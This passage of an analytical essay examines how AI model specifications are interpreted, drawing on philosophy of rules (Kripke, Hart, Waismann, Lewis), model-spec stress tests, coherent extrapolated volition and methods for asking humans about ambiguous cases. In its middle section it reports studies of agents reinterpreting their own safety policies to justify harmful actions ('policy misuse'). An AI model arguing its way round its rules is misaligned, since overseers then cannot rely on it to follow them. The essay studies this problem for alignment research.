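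OpenAI's second copy was also a useful control. It showed that training on stories of bad AIs helped too, perhaps because any discussion of ethics makes a model more likely to recognise an ethical choice. So when a model behaves better after training on documents that recommend good behaviour, the recommendation may not be the reason. The cheese experiment is better evidence that the content of the specification matters, because two specifications led to different generalisations from the same examples. The fall from 68% to 5% is larger and matters more, but it is weaker evidence on this point.

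### Readers who disagree

Even a model that had learned the specification perfectly would have to apply it, and so would anyone checking its work. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, looked for cases where applying a specification is hard. From a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, they generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a company that provides internet access to rich cities and poor rural areas asks whether it should charge the poor areas less. Claude Opus 4's answer strongly favored lower prices on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1's emphasized the need for profit.

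Zhang and colleagues gave the requests to twelve models from four companies and scored each response from 0 (strongly against a given value) to 6 (strongly for it). At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 of the requests. On more than 70,000, some models favoured the value and others opposed it.

Models from different companies have different specifications, so they can disagree even if none of them is faulty. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared five OpenAI models with OpenAI's own Model Spec. All five violated it 5 to 13 times more often on the requests that had divided the twelve models most. Many of these requests exposed a contradiction or an ambiguity in the text, and the study found thousands of such cases. For example, the principle "assume best intentions" often conflicted with restrictions on dangerous information. If a user might be a researcher or might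 be planning harm, answering could break the restriction, but refusing could break the principle.

These figures don't measure how often the Model Spec breaks down in ordinary use, because the researchers built every request around a conflict. They also go too far in reasoning that models trained on similar principles shouldn't diverge sharply unless the principles are contradictory or ambiguous. Yang and Park's models diverged sharply on identical examples because of a random seed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining and other parts of training may explain some of the divergence.

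The most direct evidence of ambiguity comes from the graders. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether responses complied with the Model Spec, and their agreement came to 0.42 on a measure called Fleiss's kappa. The measure corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two graders would agree 60% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.42 means they agreed about 77% of the time. In one dispute, a user asked a model to rework some material and the model raised objections to it. Gemini approved because the Model Spec compares the model to a conscientious employee who may push back. Claude disapproved because the user had only asked for a transformation of their own text, which the Model Spec allows.

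Low agreement between graders also makes the count of violations less certain, since one grader may pass a response that another fails. OpenAI wants a reader to be able to write a response that another reader will recognise as clearly following or breaking the rules, except in marginal cases that require judgement, but many responses to requests like these are marginal cases.

### Kripke's regress or ordinary vagueness

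Most of these disputes arise because the rule is vague, not because of the regress that Kripke's sceptic describes, in which any rule for interpreting a rule needs interpreting too. Graders interpret a vague rule differently in doubtful cases, but it also has clear cases, and its writers can settle a doubtful one by adding a sentence.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) takes this approach to an extreme. Its "constitutions" are instructions for sorting conversations into categories such as harassment, and one runs to more than 300 lines. A rule stays in only if removing it would leave some borderline case undecided, so that the answer depends on the document and not on the labeller's assumptions. If the graders' difficulty had been Kripke's regress, adding rules would not have helped, because each new rule would itself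 have needed interpreting.

The sceptic's doubts also apply to the clear cases. In one example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks a library assistant for the full text of a children's book, and printing it counts as a violation. No competent grader would dispute this, but the sceptic would still ask what makes it true that "full text" means the full text, and not the full text of any book published before next Tuesday. Even a kappa of 1 would not settle his question, since graders who agree about everything may just share a disposition. So the kappa of 0.42 is evidence of vagueness and conflicting principles, but it has no bearing on whether he is right.

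Principles can contradict each other even when none of them is vague. The writers can solve this by ranking the principles. In the 2025 version, the model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict. That settles many cases, but a model still has to recognise the conflict, and a refusal may not count as inaction if somebody urgently needs the information.

The regress does explain why no specification consists of rules alone. At some point its writers have to stop explaining and show the reader what they mean, so the Model Spec includes sample requests with compliant and non-compliant responses. More than one rule can fit these samples too. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new samples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations lead to the same verdict, and don't teach a reader what to do in hard cases. They are like the weekday cars with permits, for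 which the barrier should open under either rule. The useful examples are those for which plausible readings of the text lead to different verdicts.

OpenAI can check how its models interpret the Model Spec, but only by looking at what they do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that the company uses partly to see whether models interpret the document as intended. A failed test can expose a misreading, but a pass doesn't rule out a misreading that makes no difference to the tested cases, just as the teacher couldn't rule out a misunderstanding when the pupil had reached 1000.

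Some misreadings owe nothing to unclear wording. When Li and colleagues examined the reasoning of their email agents, they found models reinterpreting their own safety policies to justify harmful actions, which they call policy misuse. They compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One contained just the rules, another divided each rule into many subrules, and the last explained the values behind each rule at about the same length as the subrules. Both additions reduced misaligned actions overall. Policy misuse changed as follows:

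| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Subrules work by covering more cases, but a model can still exploit a case they miss. A reason can apply to cases nobody listed, which may be why giving reasons worked better. If the stated reason for protecting confidential files is that a leak would hurt other people, a leak is harder to present as compliance. But the comparison covers only five rules, two models and one type of test. It doesn't show that reasons are always better, and for some work, such as tax inspection, subrules are preferable.

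To prevent such excuses, the 2025 Model Spec adds a rule that nothing lower in the chain of command, including the model's own earlier messages, may influence how the model interprets a higher principle. This rule is as open to reinterpretation as the ones it protects. A model that had learned to argue its way round a safety policy could do the same with this rule, and with any further rule against doing so. The reasons in Li and colleagues' documents are, in principle, just as easy to twist. They helped because training on them changed how the models applied the five rules to new cases, and adding more text could not have done that for a model already disposed to misread it.

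## New cases that the intended rule does not settle

The company with the car park barrier knew how it wanted to treat Sunday drivers, even though it forgot to label any Sunday cars. Its system only had to match what the company wanted. But people sometimes make a rule and later meet a case they never considered. They may have no view about it, and their earlier decisions may not settle it. A trained system will still respond, but the standard s may have no entry to compare its response with.

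### Hidden answers and missing answers

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the best-known example in 1958. A rule forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he considered a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and they wanted a quiet park. They never considered whether to give up a little quiet for children who enjoy toy cars, so their purpose doesn't settle the case either. Hart thought somebody has to choose between the quiet and the children's enjoyment, and that this choice makes the original aim more definite.

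Hart took the term "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, as Zeifert explains in *Rethinking Hart*. In a 1945 paper, Waismann imagined a creature that seems to be a cat but later grows gigantic, or comes back to life after dying. We could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. *Open Texture and Analyticity* reads Waismann as holding that nothing has yet determined whether the word "cat" applies, so we couldn't find out by examining the animal more closely or by surveying how people have used the word.

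*The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle* describes open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and adds that more accurate rules can cure vagueness but not open texture. A town council could settle whether toy cars are vehicles by defining a vehicle as anything with a motor and wheels. The definition would still leave open whether a motorized machine that rolls on four balls is a vehicle, because nobody has decided whether a ball is a wheel.

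Suppose an ambulance comes to the park to fetch an injured jogger. The council never mentioned ambulances, but every councillor would say at once that the gate should open, and would think that anyone who kept it shut had misunderstood the rule. The answer exists, though a system that has only examples to go on has no access to it. Now suppose a small delivery robot arrives with lunches for people on the benches. A councillor would keep it out if asked about "unattended motor vehicles" but let it in if asked about "a trolley that brings people their lunch". People nearly always give an answer when asked, so giving one doesn't show that they already had it. No answer exists if neither a steady disposition nor anything they have accepted settles the case.

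The rule has an answer for ambulances that the examples leave underdetermined, but it is indeterminate for robots because it has no answer for them. Kripke's sceptic claims that every entry in s is blank. Waismann claims only that some are, which is much easier to accept, and his example works only if people correctly call ordinary cats "cats". A missing answer is also different from permission to respond either way. If the council had decided to let the gatekeeper choose whether to admit robots, both responses would be right. As things stand, neither is right or wrong by the council's rule.

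*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not satisfactorily separating points about meaning from points about what we can know. The difference matters for a machine because studying the council further would reveal what to do about the ambulance but not about the robot.

### Meaning that people settle over time

George Wilson, one of Kripke's interpreters, thinks much more of meaning is like the robot case. He thinks the sceptic refutes only "classical realism", the view that speakers first pick out a property and attach a word to it, so that the property settles every use in advance. On his alternative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a word's meaning is "settled only over the course of time". There are still facts about meaning, but speakers don't fix them all at the start.

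This account fits the park case well. If the council votes in June to admit delivery robots, it would be odd to say that the councillors had discovered what "vehicle" always meant. The account fits the case of Wittgenstein's pupil less well, because 1002 was the right step after 1000 before anyone took it, and the teacher had nothing left to settle. Wilson could reply that other people settled it long ago, but then he has to explain how they settled steps that nobody had taken, which is what the sceptic asked about "+".

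Kremer argues that Wilson's view may amount to subjectivism, because if "vehicle" means whatever people eventually decide it means, it is hard to see how they could be wrong. Miller argues that the view is defeated by the sceptical challenge it was meant to avoid. The June decision, for instance, is itself made of words, so the sceptic can ask what makes "delivery robot" cover next year's models.

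### What people would want under better conditions

Another proposal is to fill the blank entries without waiting for June. The councillors may have no view about robots now, but perhaps they would form one if they knew more and thought for longer.

David Lewis, who also proposed the ranking of natural properties, gave a general theory of this kind in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989). He holds that values are exactly the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To value something is to want to want it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible. Lewis accepts that the theory reduces facts about value to facts about psychology, but denies that it makes whatever we think about value automatically true, since we may not have imagined things fully enough. He also denies that different things would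 have been values if our dispositions had been different, but admits that the theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying this.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed something similar as the goal for an extremely powerful AI system. His starting point is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. There is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and a helper who knew where the diamond was would not simply hand over box A. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition, and "extrapolating" it means working out what Fred would want under several improvements:

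| Improvement | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|
| Fred knows more | He would ask for box B |
| He thinks faster | He has an elaborate plan to reach a banana with ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought he would prefer a simple one |
| He is more the person he wishes he were | He decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred, and would be horrified if he hated less |
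| He has grown up further together with other people | His wishes develop in company, not alone in a padded cell |

The system would then act on wishes that many people share once it has extrapolated them.

We can apply this to the park in three steps. The gate should do what the council wants. The council has no view about robots, so the gate should do what the council would want under some better conditions, C. The standard is therefore

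s(x) = the response the council would choose for x under C.

The right-hand side of the formula contains only facts about dispositions, so the formula defines "should" in terms of an idealised "would". It has the same structure as Warren's account of what Jones means, with C in place of normal conditions, and is open to a similar charge of circularity.

Suppose we describe C neutrally. Each councillor has read every report on delivery robots and slept for eight hours, and they have all debated for thirty days. This description allows one councillor to win the debate by bullying the others, and the bully's opinion would then count as correct under the formula. We could add that the councillors must reason well and give each consideration its proper weight. That excludes the bully, but we now need to know the proper weight of a quiet park, which is what we were asking.

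Lewis would reject the first half of this dilemma. To call the ideal council's choice wrong, we need a standard that the choice fails to meet, and he held that values cannot differ from what we are disposed to value under ideal conditions. *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (Svavarsdóttir 2020) quotes his challenge to doubters to tell a detailed story in which something specific is a value although we are not disposed to value it. Svavarsdóttir answers that somebody can care about having extremely clean and tidy surroundings while doubting that this has great value, and that a theological story would supply the detail Lewis wanted. She concludes that he has not shown that his theory captures the ordinary concept of value, but she leaves open that we might adopt it as a reform.

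A reform might be enough for the council. It could pass a motion that the gate should do whatever the council would choose after thirty days' debate. But that formula would get its authority from the council's actual vote, and the council could repeal it.

Svavarsdóttir also considers the "So what?" objection: why should a fact about our dispositions matter when we examine our own commitments? She suggests that the defender could reply that we raise questions of value to go through the thinking and feeling, not to learn a fact about ourselves. An oracle who announced the answer would then be as unwelcome as someone who names the killer when we are on the first page of a thriller. If that reply is right, having a machine calculate the councillors' ideal choice for them would defeat part of the purpose of raising the question.

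Yudkowsky replies to the dilemma that the first description of the conditions doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to be good enough for the system to work out which description people would prefer, and the system can then use that one instead. He admits that this requires a satisfactory starting point, and that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different final definitions, each of which people would prefer under the conditions it describes. That preference is weak evidence for a definition anyway, because a council that a lobbyist had won over would probably approve of the debate in which it happened.

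Arbital's wiki page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* concedes that even "know more" seems value-laden. It suggests that developers would first need a system that could learn what people mean by such terms, and it regards the proposal as far too hard for a first attempt. It also says that extrapolation needn't settle every disagreement. If people would coherently want not to die but would differ about pizza toppings, the system should protect their lives and not intervene over toppings.

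Yudkowsky had built a similar caution into the original proposal. He used "spread" for cases where the extrapolated wish is unpredictable, "muddle" for cases where it contradicts itself, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. Distance should weaken a positive instruction much faster than a warning. If our remote descendants would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand, the system shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying it. When spread and muddle grow too large, the system should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

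These replies work best when people's existing wishes settle the answer and they lack only a fact. Fred already wanted the diamond, and one more fact connects that wish to box B. But the councillors have never weighed quiet against hot lunches, so facts about robots may not tell them how to. Better-informed versions of the council might reach different conclusions depending on who spoke first. We could ask the actual councillors which of these imagined councils they trust, but they may have no settled view on that either. To ask what a better council would say, we would first have to decide which council is better. The imagined councils can still serve as advisers, and if nearly all of them would reject an option, that is a good reason to avoid it. Where they disagree, the actual councillors have to decide which to follow.

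On Crispin Wright's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, a person's best judgement about what she intends determines what she intends. He thinks meaning is similar enough to intention for the account to help explain it too. When Wittgenstein's teacher says he meant the pupil to write 1002, his judgement determines what he meant, if he makes it in good conditions. He doesn't infer it from evidence about his past thoughts, so the account would explain how people can know what they mean without inference.

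The word "best" raises the same dilemma. Wright answers that we may presume a person's judgement about her own intentions is good unless something, such as signs of self-deception, counts against it. Boghossian objected in 1989 that a judgement already has content, so judgements can't be what gives all thoughts their content. But Wright takes judgement as primitive, so he isn't trying to explain where all content comes from. His account also gives a sensible result for the robot. If a councillor's best judgement is that she had no intention about robots, then she had none.

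### Asking when the candidate rules disagree

A system could instead detect when its examples don't settle a case, and ask. Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues have worked on this under the name "concept extrapolation". *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. It is meant to deal with "model splintering", in which concepts shift as the world changes.

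AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, discusses mass as one example. When special relativity replaces Newton's physics, the concept can be extended as rest mass, which stays the same at every speed, or as relativistic mass, which grows with speed. The two are almost equal for anything Newton could have weighed, but at 60% of the speed of light relativistic mass is 25% larger. Newton had said nothing that settled which to use, so even a perfect student of his work could only have reported that both extensions were possible.

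To report this, a system needs more than one candidate rule. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several functions that all fit the labelled examples, then chooses among them by requesting labels for the most informative new cases. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) explains that such methods add a score for how badly each function fits the labels to a score that penalises pairs of functions for agreeing on extra, unlabelled cases. They therefore need unlabelled cases on which the rival rules give different answers. Armstrong's group tried its own algorithm on the video game with the moved coin, and *CoinRun* describes success in that one environment as "a good start".

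Suppose the council trains a camera-controlled gate on 100 arrivals at the park: 60 people on foot, 30 cars and 10 heavy motorcycles. The system finds three rules that fit every label.

| Arrival | "No motors" | "Nothing over 150 kg" | "Nothing that can exceed 50 km/h" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people on foot | Open | Open | Open |
| 30 cars and 10 motorcycles | Stay shut | Stay shut | Stay shut |
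| Delivery robot (40 kg, 6 km/h) | Stay shut | Open | Open |

A vote among the rules would open the gate by two to one, but that is no reason to open it, since the system could easily have found three rules about motors and one about weight. Suppose the system instead gives the first rule a probability of a half. Admitting a robot the council doesn't want costs £40, turning away one it does want costs £10, and a question takes £3 of an official's time. Opening the gate then has an expected cost of £20 and keeping it shut £5, so the system should ask. If q is the probability that the council wants the robot kept out, asking is cheapest when

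40q > 3 and 10(1 − q) > 3,

which means when q is between 0.075 and 0.7. An answer that also covers later robots is worth more than this, because the council pays for it once.

If the official says "open", the first rule is out. The other two still give different results for a 300 kg mowing machine that moves at walking pace, so the system has to ask a second question. Two questions are always enough to decide among three candidates, provided that each question separates at least one candidate from the others. Longer lists can take more questions. In the car park barrier example, the company would have to answer six questions to get from 64 remaining rules to one, which is the same as labelling all six remaining inputs. Asking saves work only if the learner's preferences have already excluded most of the candidates, and those preferences may also have excluded the intended rule.

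In the park example, all three rules would keep out the ambulance, so the system would detect no disagreement and would not ask anyone, although every councillor knows the answer.

Some researchers have studied how few questions a system needs to ask when mistakes are irreversible. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), each action has some probability of avoiding disaster, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Even a 99.9% chance of safety at every step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, and it aims to become nearly as safe as the mentor while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. In the follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the mentor's answers are the only feedback the agent receives. But the mentor in this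 model always has an answer, because it reports a fixed policy that covers every situation.

Recent experiments with language models make a similar assumption. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), a model asks questions to discover goals that a person has left out of a robot's instructions. A second model plays the person and answers from a complete list of goals that the researchers supply. This is a fair test of whether a model can find answers the person already has. Testing whether it notices when there is no answer to find would require a respondent who sometimes has none.

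Even when there is an answer, the person may be unable to give it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses training a system to label computer code, some of which has failures too subtle for a human evaluator to detect. The training examples may fit both "say whether the code works" and "say whether the evaluator would think it works". These rules give different labels only when the evaluator is mistaken about the code, so asking the evaluator about those cases will support the wrong rule.

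The answer can also depend on how the question is phrased, as it did for the councillor who rejected the "motor vehicle" and welcomed the "trolley". An Alignment Forum post, *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation*, discusses an AI system that would respond to such cases by asking people how they want to be asked. This could help if the council has views about fair wording. But the council's answer may depend on how this new question is worded, so at some point the system has to ask a question whose wording nobody has approved.

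If the council's intended rule gives no answer about robots, the probability of a half was at most a forecast of what the council would decide, not the probability that it already wanted them kept out. The official who takes the system's call is then making policy, perhaps without knowing it, and the system can't tell from the answer whether the official had the authority to do so. It would be better to send the question to the full council and keep robots outside in the meantime, since the council can make up for late lunches more easily than for an injured child. If the council votes to admit robots, the gate should open for them from then on, but turning them away before the vote did not break the council's rule.
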